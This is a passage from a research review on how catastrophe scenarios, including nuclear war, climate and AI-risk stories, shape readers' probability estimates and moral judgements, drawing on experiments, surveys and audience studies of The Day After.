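Giving a separate probability for each cause can also make an event seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 online participants that everybody had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. Another read about seven kinds of flea that could carry the infection, and a third read the same list with a probability for each kind, such as 8 percent, adding up to 58 percent. All three groups then rated how likely people were to catch the infection, on a scale from "not likely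 at all" to "extremely likely". Seeing the small separate probabilities made the infection seem less likely, even though every participant had read the correct total. Knowing only that there were several causes did not have this effect.

Karmarkar and Kupor think that people partly average the separate figures rather than add them. In other experiments, mentioning an additional unlikely cause lowered the perceived risk even when it raised the actual risk. They preregistered 12 of their 13 experiments, publishing their plans in advance, which makes this some of the stronger recent evidence on unpacking. The experiments are not replications of Carroll's election study or the other imagination experiments, which used small samples and were run before preregistration was common.

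If the effect carries over, a list of ten routes to an AI catastrophe may alarm readers. Putting a 2 percent chance beside each route may instead reassure them, which could be just as mistaken.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts for the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes usually forecast better. They also changed their minds more readily, which was a weakness when Tetlock gave them scenarios.

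In one exercise, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, the experts judged how likely Canada was to break up. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100 percent. They then worked through branching scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these branches added up to 158 percent on average, and to 209 percent among foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan adds, in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Knowing a lot about Canada presumably made it easier to imagine how each branch might happen. Tetlock thought that so many vivid images and plausible plots made it "increasingly taxing" for people to keep the other possibilities in mind.

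When foxes adjusted their figures down to a total of 100 percent, they tended not to return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. They had evidently inflated some branches more than others. If they had inflated every branch equally, dividing each figure by 2.09 would have restored the original forecasts. Hedgehogs were more likely to dismiss the odd hypotheticals, which protected them.

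Caplan also reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. This is limited evidence against scenarios, because the exercises covered only two subjects, the future of Canada and the Japanese economy. Canada stayed together, so anything that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to make the forecasts less accurate. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made them more accurate. The totals are better evidence, because probabilities that add up to 209 percent are wrong whatever happens.

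### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped to run a large experiment that gave more favourable results for scenarios. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned their forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The training took about 45 minutes. The analysis of the first year, September 2011 to April 2012, covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

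Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. The test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.2 and 0.14 standard deviations, which are small but impressive for a lesson of less than an hour. Among people working in teams, those with scenario training had an average score of 0.36 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.42 for those without training (lower is better). In the last week, the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones, at 0.24 against 0.22. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

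This doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because the scenario training warned people about the errors his experts had made. Forecasters learned to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to check that the probabilities of rival outcomes did not add up to more than 100 percent. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that they also practised examining their assumptions and considering best and worst cases. The tournament is therefore evidence for using scenarios together with those checks, which someone reading a frightening scenario at home doesn't get. The probability training, which taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, did better than the scenario training and didn't ask them to imagine new futures.

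### Several contrasting scenarios

Planners often recommend a set of contrasting scenarios, partly because it should widen people's estimates and stop them fixing on one future. Some evidence suggests it does. Hirt and Markman found in 1995 that asking people to explain other possible outcomes reduced the bias that came from explaining one. This also fits support theory, since explaining the alternatives unpacks them.

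But Koriat and colleagues found that prompting people to consider alternative answers did little to reduce their overestimates in the word association task. They think each new outcome changes how people see the starting condition, so incompatible outcomes can each seem likely in turn. Tetlock's foxes behaved similarly. A reader of the UK government's five AI futures could find each one quite convincing and give them probabilities that add up to far more than 100 percent.

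These results may differ because Hirt and Markman's participants had to explain how another outcome could happen, which takes more effort than noticing that it exists. If so, readers will get more from a second ending when they have to work out for themselves what would cause it. Even then, they could improve a single estimate without widening their range. For example, someone could move from 30 to 20 percent and be just as confident as before.

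### From elections to unprecedented catastrophes

Kahn said that scenarios could provide "ersatz experience" when there was no real experience to draw on, and Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the dawn of nuclear weapons as an example. A voter in 1976 had polls and a long record of elections to go on. People have little comparable evidence about nuclear war or AI takeover, so a vivid story may sway them more easily. But such events are also hard to picture, and in the experiment by Sherman and colleagues, difficulty imagining an event lowered people's estimates of its likelihood. The two effects could partly cancel out, and the balance probably depends on how well the scenario is written.

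Imagining a personal event can make it seem more likely, but part of this effect may not apply to catastrophes. Someone who repeatedly imagines giving blood may form an intention to do it, and would then be right to think it more likely. Ordinary readers can't make a nuclear war more likely by intending it. Imagining an arrest or an illness is a closer parallel because people don't intend those either, but both are more familiar than nuclear war.

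Measurement is harder too. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that likelihood estimates for such unusual events would cluster near zero. The same could easily happen with human extinction. A reader might triple their estimate, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and show no change on a five-point scale.

The hardest problem is deciding whether a rise in an estimate is a mistake. Koriat and colleagues could check their students' estimates against surveys, and Redelmeier and colleagues had records of real patients. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a higher estimate may be an illusion or a sensible correction. Long-range forecasting research has not removed this problem. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested experts on rare changes that had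 precedents, so the experts had earlier cases to count. In a 2015 class for the website Edge, Tetlock said it was very hard for anyone to do much better than chance on questions about five years ahead.

A familiar scenario doesn't always make people act as if the event were likely. Axios points out that the United States and other countries failed to anticipate COVID-19 despite several outbreaks of new diseases and many reports and war games about a pandemic. Officials may have thought a pandemic likely and still neglected to prepare, so the episode doesn't show what they believed. But it is a reason not to assume that rehearsing a disaster necessarily makes people expect it.

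Given these experiments, a catastrophe scenario will probably raise many readers' estimates of the disaster's likelihood somewhat, at least in the minutes after reading, when researchers usually ask. The rise should be larger for people who had never thought about how the disaster could happen. It should also be larger for people who read several accounts of, for example, how AI could destroy humanity but none in which things go well, because they have considered only one side of the question in detail.

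## Experiments on repetition, gradual steps and moral acceptance

People can come to believe a disaster is more likely without finding it more acceptable. A more serious criticism of catastrophe scenarios is that they weaken moral objections, so that readers tolerate what they would once have condemned. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this claim, though mostly with short descriptions of wrongdoing, games played for money and survey questions about nuclear strikes.

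### Reading about the same wrong again

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) describes seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants read about some acts, then rated how unethical those acts and new ones were. The acts included sharing fake news, real and hypothetical business misconduct, and everyday wrongs. People judged the familiar acts less unethical and less deserving of punishment than the new ones. The hypothetical cases are the most relevant to catastrophe scenarios, which are also hypothetical.

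Effron attributes the change mainly to dulled emotion. Repeating a description weakened the bad feelings it produced, and people who felt less bad judged less harshly. When Effron told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared. This complicates the claim, made by some of Kahn's critics, that his detached tone made nuclear war seem ordinary. A detached reader may be less susceptible to this effect, but may also be more lenient from the start.

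In these experiments, people read the descriptions one after another and gave their ratings minutes later. People who follow nuclear policy or AI risk encounter similar stories over weeks, among everything else. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tried to get closer to that experience in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*. For 15 days they texted American adults five news headlines a day and paid them a few cents to reply with a rating of how interesting each one was. Some headlines were invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and these arrived either once or every day. The day after the texts ended, 607 people rated eight headlines they had received and eight new ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

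People rated the new wrongdoings 80.85 on average for how unethical they seemed, and the repeated ones 79.40. The effect size (d_z), which is the average difference divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual people's differences, was 0.12. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 would judge the repeated headlines more leniently and 45 more harshly. In two of Effron's earlier experiments with similar headlines, ratings dropped by about 3 points and the effect size was 0.25.

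Reduced anger seems to explain most of the drop. In a statistical model, Pillai and colleagues attributed 0.97 points to people feeling less angry about the repeated wrongdoings and 0.25 points to the acts seeming less unusual. They warn that such a model can't prove causation. Participants probably weren't just answering to please the researchers, since only three of the 607 guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgement.

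Each further repetition had a smaller effect. Ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, so each doubling lowered them by about 0.55 points, and going from one view to 16 lowered them by about 2.2. If the same curve continued, which is a big assumption, 1,000 views would lower the rating by only about 5.5 points, from roughly 81 to 75, and most people would still call an act with that rating a serious wrong.

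Repetition also made the invented headlines seem truer, raising the average truth rating from 47.33 to 51.12. Critics of catastrophe scenarios fear a similar combination, in which people find the scenarios more believable but care less about them. But these participants were judging whether something had already happened, and a reader who finds a report of past misconduct more credible doesn't necessarily think a future disaster is more likely.

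Pillai and colleagues think that a wrongdoing's notoriety might make people judge it more harshly. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people. Participants read about corporate misconduct several times, each time from a different news outlet or individual. In most of the experiments that measured it, repetition still made their judgements less harsh. In the last experiment, Brady and Effron also told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer reduced their condemnation, apparently because they took the outcry as a sign that the act was notorious.

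Two of these experiments appear in the online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*. The table lists them after the earlier results.

| How people met the wrongdoing | Participants | Fall in "unethical" rating (out of 100) | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines minutes apart (Effron, two experiments) | 1,261 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Text messages over 15 days (Pillai and colleagues) | 607 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
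| Headlines from different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| The same headline from different social media users | 807 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

The experiment with different news outlets used three versions of each headline, so people had apparently grown a little used to the wrongdoing itself, not just tired of one set of words. Of the four experiments, this one is the closest to reading several accounts of the same catastrophe by different writers, although a headline takes seconds to read and Jacobsen's book takes hours.

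Another team has replicated an early version of the effect. Effron and Medha Raj had reported that people found it less unethical to publish or share a fake-news headline if they had seen it before. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand published a new test in *Nature Communications* in 2025. FORRT's *Misinformation and Morality*, an entry in a public register of replications, classes it as successful and quotes its finding of "a clear conceptual replication", meaning that it tested the same idea without copying every detail of the original method. The register's verdict covers the effect of repetition on how harshly people condemn fake news, but not the study's other subject, how far the effect generalises. A successful replication with fake news is no evidence about attitudes to war or extinction.

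Together, the experiments make a small moral-repetition effect fairly believable. Pillai and colleagues argue that a small shift could matter when millions of people read about the same scandal. Whether it does depends on how many of them are close to changing their minds. A shift of one or two points won't turn a firm opponent of nuclear weapons into a supporter, but it could lead someone undecided about a "limited" strike to support one.

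### Cheating by small steps

In a stepwise scenario, each event is new and slightly worse than the one before. People might accept each small change because it hardly differs from one they have already accepted. The best-known experiment on this idea is in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009).

In one experiment, 76 people acted as watchdogs, judging photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money it contained. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed honest for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds, both groups judged identical estimates. Participants who had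 seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen the jump.

Approvers earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved, but they had a one-in-ten chance of being inspected and fined $5 if the figure was badly wrong. Knowingly approving a badly wrong $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents minus an expected fine of 50 cents, an expected gain of six cents. With so little to gain from dishonesty, many approvers may have believed the estimates they signed.

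A second experiment, with 74 people, points the same way. After 12 rounds, participants estimated the money in the jar themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual rise had apparently changed how much money they thought was there. If so, they had misjudged the facts more than they had lowered their moral standards.

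There is good reason to doubt the data behind these findings. Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* is part of a project in which Francesca Gino's co-authors explain where the data in their joint papers came from. In it, Max Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and that he never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. He later took part in a direct replication of one representative experiment, which did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025 he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* listing includes one failed replication and no successful ones.

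Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* describes substantial evidence of separate frauds by Gino and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely in two studies behind a different paper, published in 2012. Both deny wrongdoing. That evidence does not show that anyone invented the penny-jar data.

The 2009 paper also has a discrepancy in its second experiment. Gino and Bazerman compare approval rates in two rounds using a test on 200 observations, but 74 people judging two estimates each would produce only 148. This may be an innocent mistake. But with no raw data from the co-author, a failed replication and one of the two researchers disowning the result, the paper can't be used as evidence that gradual steps make people more accepting. It still clearly describes a way to test the idea.

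Reeck and Ariely (2025) reported six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could lead people into continuous cheating. Gradual change was one of the conditions that made this easier. Given the evidence about Ariely's earlier work, it would be wise to wait for an independent replication. The experiments also concern people's own cheating, which is different from a reader's tolerance of what characters do in a story.

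### When a sudden offer is more tempting

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite of a slippery slope in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students played the head of a construction company in the first experiment. Over five rounds, they bid against a rival for a contract worth $120,000 and could bribe the official who awarded it.

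Some players could invite the official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others had to start with a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and could then add the holiday. The total cost was the same either way. Players were much more likely to bribe the official with the holiday when they could do it in one step. The pattern held in three more experiments, including one in which players earned real money and one in which people took all the roles.

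The students consistently rated the larger bribe less moral than the smaller one. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to excuse a single bad act than a series of them. The gradual route also required two decisions, which gave students an extra chance to stop. Kahn hoped that the rungs of his escalation ladder would also provide chances to stop.

These experiments don't directly contradict the penny-jar study, because bribing an official is different from failing to notice somebody else's cheating. But they do show that gradual steps don't always make serious wrongdoing easier. The researchers made their data and materials public.

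A reader of a stepwise scenario neither approves the steps nor profits from them, so both designs test the normalisation claim only indirectly. A closer test would ask people to judge the same nuclear strike after reading different versions of a crisis. One group would read about a crisis that escalates step by step, and another about a sudden attack with equally bad consequences. If the first group judged the strike less wrong, the gradual steps would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to keep the attacker's reasons the same in both versions, since a president who has tried everything else may seem to have a better excuse than one who strikes without warning.

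### Victims and support for a nuclear strike

Survey experiments suggest that many Americans do not find nuclear war unthinkable. Kahn's reviewer in The New York Review of Books had earlier thought that most people relied on it being unthinkable. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found only a weak public aversion to using nuclear weapons. People's answers depended mostly on whether the weapons would be militarily useful.

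In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino later recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945 as a hypothetical war with Iran. Respondents easily set aside their objections to killing civilians under the pressures of that war. This gave little support to the idea of a growing nuclear taboo, which some scholars infer from polls showing that Americans' approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has fallen considerably since 1945. People may condemn a past bombing more readily than one that promises to end a war their own country is fighting.

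These results weaken one version of the normalisation argument, which assumes there is a strong taboo for scenarios to erode. The experiments took place decades after Kahn's books, so they can't show whether he and other strategists had already eroded it. For scenario writers, how people respond when they learn about the victims matters more in practice.

Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells tested this in two survey experiments with representative samples of Americans in 2018, when the United States and North Korea had been exchanging threats. In one experiment, some respondents read vivid descriptions of what conventional and nuclear attacks do to people and buildings. In the other, some read about the chance of nuclear retaliation. The War Prevention Initiative, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, summarises their paper, *Still taboo?*.

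Vivid detail about the harm lowered support for a nuclear strike. It also made people more sympathetic towards the civilians and less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. Without such detail, many respondents, sometimes a majority, seemed willing to carry out an attack.

People were more supportive of the strike when the president had decided on it than when the decision was theirs. Scenarios usually show leaders making the choices, so readers may defer to a fictional president in a way they would not if asked what they would do themselves. But vivid information lowered support for the president's decision too.

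The War Prevention Initiative concludes that campaigners should describe burns, radiation and overwhelmed hospitals in more detail. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments support the main point. They also suggest that concrete information can bring ordinary people closer to the victims' point of view, though a survey of the public can't show whether it would do the same for the strategists Cohn studied.

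What happens in a scenario may therefore matter more than its step-by-step form. At rung 26 of Kahn's ladder, a bomb falls on an empty mountain top and kills no one, whereas Jacobsen's book and *The Day After* show people dying. If the survey results also apply to scenarios, a story without victims is more likely to leave nuclear use seeming tolerable, even if both kinds of story are equally orderly.

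Repetition could weaken the effect of vivid detail, since both seem to work partly through people's feelings. A first account of burned civilians might reduce support for a strike more than a tenth would. The small effects in the headline experiments suggest that people who read such accounts repeatedly would keep most of their objections, but headlines about cosmetics companies are too different from accounts of nuclear attacks to establish this. To test it, researchers would need to show people vivid accounts of such attacks over several weeks and ask about their support for a strike each time.

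Public opinion in Russia is a rough real-world comparison. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russians heard a lot of nuclear rhetoric from their leaders, and some observers feared it would weaken the nuclear taboo. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco tested this with a survey experiment. They asked a representative sample of Russians about using nuclear weapons against NATO countries and found that opinion had remained stable.

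That is modest evidence against the idea that hearing about nuclear use makes people accept it, but other influences could have hidden an effect. The rhetoric may have made some Russians more comfortable with the idea of a nuclear exchange while the war made others more afraid of one, and people in a wartime autocracy may not tell a pollster what they think.

### Wrongs by other people and harm to the reader

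Most of this research is about people who do something wrong. In the headline experiments, readers get angry at a company that harms animals. With repetition, their anger fades a little and the act seems slightly less bad. But a catastrophe scenario may have no obvious culprit. If a false alarm leads two frightened governments into a nuclear war, readers may feel fear or grief more than anger, and it isn't clear what "less unethical" would mean for the war as a whole.

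Readers who expect to die in a nuclear war also have a selfish reason to oppose it, and that reason can survive a loss of moral outrage. Koch and Wells tested an appeal to self-interest in their retaliation experiment. People were less likely to support a strike when they read about an explicit risk that the enemy would strike back. The experiment did not repeat the warning, however, so it can't show whether people would get used to a threat to their own lives. When Szpunar and Schacter had students repeatedly imagine unpleasant events, the events did not lose their emotional force, but they were very minor threats.

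AI scenarios combine elements of corporate misconduct and a threat to the reader. The decisions of OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, resemble the corporate wrongdoing in Effron's experiments. Someone who has read many stories about companies racing ahead with unsafe AI might therefore become a little less angry at a real company that does it, perhaps because it seems normal for the industry, but could remain just as opposed to human extinction.

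Researchers could test for that change by asking participants how wrong it would be for a company to release a system that had failed a safety test, and what penalty the company should face.

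## Studies of audiences for disaster films and stories

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City. Unlike volunteers in laboratory experiments, who read what a researcher gives them, these viewers chose to watch. Researchers carried out dozens of studies of the film, so we know more about how it affected the public than we do for almost any other catastrophe story.

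### A film that both sides expected to change minds

The film follows doctors, farmers and airmen in and around Lawrence, Kansas. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how a crisis in Germany worsens in the background while a farming family prepares for a wedding. Then the missiles fall, and many survivors die of radiation sickness. The film-makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

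*The Day After* is only loosely a stepwise scenario, because viewers learn much more about the aftermath of nuclear war than about the decisions that led to it. Researchers also had no equally vivid film without the escalation to compare it with, so their studies can show how people respond to seeing a catastrophe on screen, but not whether showing the steps towards it changes that response.

At the time, some American officials were telling the public that nuclear war was survivable. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under-secretary of defence, recommended sheltering in a ditch covered with doors and dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". Overpeck borrows the scholar Edward Schiappa's word "domesticate" to describe how such talk put nuclear war in household terms. If anything made nuclear war seem tolerable in 1983, it was probably this kind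 of reassurance, which the film contradicted.

Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and hoped to recruit millions. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers. Some viewers were very upset, but the hotlines received few calls. ABC reported about 1,000, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers.

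### What the surveys found

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and questioned the same people again afterwards. In *Fallout From The Day After*, they report that nuclear war was more on people's minds after the film. People also rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as lower, and had less desire to survive one. They felt more passive about nuclear war and less confident that they could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say that they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

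Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy around it contributed to its impact. This is plausible because weeks of magazine covers and arguments had reached people who didn't watch it. But non-viewers may also have been reacting to the coming deployment of new US missiles in Europe, or the first interview may have started them thinking about nuclear war. If the publicity had already affected non-viewers, they aren't a clean comparison group.

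Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman's panel study, which also questioned people before and after the broadcast, had similar results. They found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. Thinking and worry both rose more among less educated viewers. Viewers also became more pessimistic about practical matters such as food, shelter, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. Fiske (1986) reviewed this study and many others of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*.

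The clearest effect of *The Day After* was to make nuclear war more familiar by giving viewers a more detailed picture of it. Before the broadcast, Americans already expected nuclear war to be terrible, but they tended to describe it in abstract terms such as "utter destruction" and to mention ruined buildings more than injured people. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film.

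Fiske lists more than a dozen studies of *The Day After*, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and none found that the film changed people's nuclear policy preferences. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys in which views on nuclear war and armaments stayed much the same. The surveys also showed an unexpected "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan.

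Opinion on a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons may have held steady partly because about 77 percent of Americans already supported one. But that doesn't explain why views on defence spending also held steady. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme followed through the broadcast. One supported the freeze and saw the film as a slap in the face for complacent people. The other supported nuclear deterrence and called it propaganda. The families agreed on what the film's message was, but neither changed its opinion.

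The studies disagree about whether the film changed how likely people thought nuclear war was. Schofield and Pavelchak found that estimates of its probability shifted, but Fiske concludes from the wider set of studies that the film had essentially no effect on them, or on people's sense that they could influence events. Overpeck adds that *Time* magazine reported a poll in which more people thought nuclear war was *less* likely after watching. A film about nuclear war evidently doesn't have to make an audience expect one, even though laboratory experiments have usually found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Americans in 1983 had been thinking about nuclear war for decades, and in a Pittsburgh survey published that year, people put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about a third on average. The film may therefore have told them little that would change their estimates.

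Most of the effects that researchers followed up were short-lived. Fiske reports that the rise in attention faded after several weeks, while the emotional impact lasted at least a couple of weeks. In 1970, a study of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, found much the same pattern. Viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences.

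None of this is evidence of habituation. Some viewers described *The Day After* as "numbing", but they had seen it only once. Nor did the studies find greater acceptance of nuclear war. Viewers who no longer wanted to survive one presumably thought it worse than before, and people can rally round a president without approving of nuclear war. The drop in confidence that Schofield and Pavelchak found is more worrying. Fiske notes that anti-nuclear activists typically believe that nuclear war is preventable but not survivable, while survivalists, who build shelters and store food, believe the reverse. A film that convinces people they would not survive, but also leaves them feeling powerless, gives them the activists' view of survival without the belief that nuclear war can be prevented.

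There is also little sign that the film made nuclear war a more legitimate subject for public debate. Hundreds of thousands of people had already marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, so it was a serious public subject before the film was shown. ABC treated it as one in the discussion it broadcast straight after the film, with Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Carl Sagan and other prominent guests.

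### Children and their parents

Many adults worried most about children. One group of education specialists advised parents not to let pre-teens watch at all. Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986), in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, telephoned a random sample of parents of 3- to 18-year-olds on the night after the broadcast. The parents reported that the film was not very upsetting overall and that older children were more upset than younger ones.

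Cantor and colleagues had predicted the age difference because young children respond mainly to what they see and hear, while older children respond more to its meaning. A teenager understands that the missiles are real and that their own town could be hit. This suggests that the film frightened people through its ideas at least as much as its images. The evidence is limited because parents may not know how upset their children are, especially teenagers, and one night is too soon to reveal lasting anxiety.

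Parents who had stopped a child from watching the film were more likely to have been upset by it themselves. They may have been protecting children from a reaction that was more common among adults. Parents also said the media had influenced their decision more than schools had, so publicity affected who saw the film as well as how people felt about it.

In *The Day After*, Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) report preliminary data from 126 American pupils in grades 2 to 6 (roughly ages 7 to 12). The children's fears of nuclear war seemed to depend on both their stage of development and world events. Overpeck finds no sign that children grew more anxious in the months after the film's broadcast, although some educators and doctors had expected this. Six months after the broadcast, one high school student told *The New York Times* that the film had helped to make nuclear weapons a major factor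 in how they would vote. Another said that he and his friends had thought it a flop and soon got tired of discussing it.

### Reagan as a viewer

Some writers believe that the film's most important effect was on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David almost six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war.

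The film upset Reagan, but he drew a lesson from it that he already believed. In a second *Diary Entry*, on 18 November, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda. His administration planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue its existing policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC immediately after the broadcast and said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which he presented as the basis of existing American policy. His remarks may have contributed to the rally effect in the telephone surveys, though the surveys can't show that they did. The episode shows how a government can accept everything in a frightening story and still use it to defend the policy that the story's admirers want to change.

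The case that the film changed policy rests mainly on what happened over the next few months. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has called it a turning point for foreign policy. The historian Beth Fischer makes a more careful version of the argument, which the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* describes and then disputes. On 31 October 1983, a senior official said in a speech that the Soviet Union was the greatest threat to world security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan spoke instead of the two countries' common interests and the danger of nuclear war. Fischer attributes the change to several shocks close together: the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September, Reagan then saw the film and received a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, and Soviet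 forces went on alert during a NATO exercise in November.

The film's effect on Reagan is hard to separate from the briefing's. He received the briefing within six weeks of seeing the film, on the day of the second diary entry, and Craig quotes Reagan's later comment that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the film in several ways. The film may have made the briefing easier to picture, but the briefing could have sobered him without it.

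There are also good reasons to doubt that the film converted Reagan. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* dates his loathing of nuclear weapons to 1945. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* notes that he had been saying publicly since April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It credits anti-nuclear protests, Congress and nervous allies with softening his position. The Hoover Institution's article instead treats the January speech as a tactical adjustment in a strategy he had held for years. These two accounts disagree about almost everything else, but both explain the shift without the film.

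By Fischer's dates, the hard-line speech on 31 October came three weeks after Reagan watched the film, so any effect on his government's public position was not immediate. The United States still deployed its new missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy. It may well have strengthened an existing fear and made him readier to act on it later, but the diary is evidence of his mood, not of a change in policy.

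### Climate disaster on screen and on the page

The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows global warming shutting down an ocean current, which causes extreme weather around the world and then a new ice age. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) studied people in Britain who went to see it. Afterwards, they were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many felt strongly motivated to act. But they thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events than they had before seeing the film.

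*Does tomorrow ever come?* also reports that viewers had trouble telling scientific fact from dramatised fiction. Their estimates of likelihood may have fallen because they recognised the sudden ice age as far-fetched and then began to doubt less dramatic events too. If so, an exaggerated scenario can make a real danger seem less likely, even while it makes people more worried about the general subject.

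American evidence is mixed. The geographer Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed the public for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) and found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who had not. However, people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, and it had attracted heavy media attention before it opened. PIPA, an American research programme on public attitudes, found no significant effect from seeing the film in its poll *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation*.

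Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues randomly assigned people to read either a short work of climate fiction or an unrelated story, so the results did not depend on who chose to read climate fiction. The climate fiction slightly strengthened several beliefs and attitudes about global warming immediately afterwards, but the effects were no longer statistically detectable a month later. *The Day After* had also faded from people's minds within weeks, despite far more publicity. Reading a single disaster story probably has little lasting effect on most people.

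### Letters from 2050

*The Day After* differed from a factual report in both form and content. A better test of what a story adds would give everyone the same facts and change only how they are told. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues came close to this in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 American parents.

Every parent read about two possible versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read about them in a formal report. A second group read letters that an AI system had written in the voice of somebody living in each future. For a third group, the system wrote the letters in the voice of the parent's own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

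The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. But they did not increase support for a package of climate policies. The two groups that read letters scored 0.01 and 0.05 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.2. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donation rates were three and four percentage points higher in the groups that read letters. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment can't exclude a gain of nine or ten points. The child's letters did no better than the stranger's on either measure.

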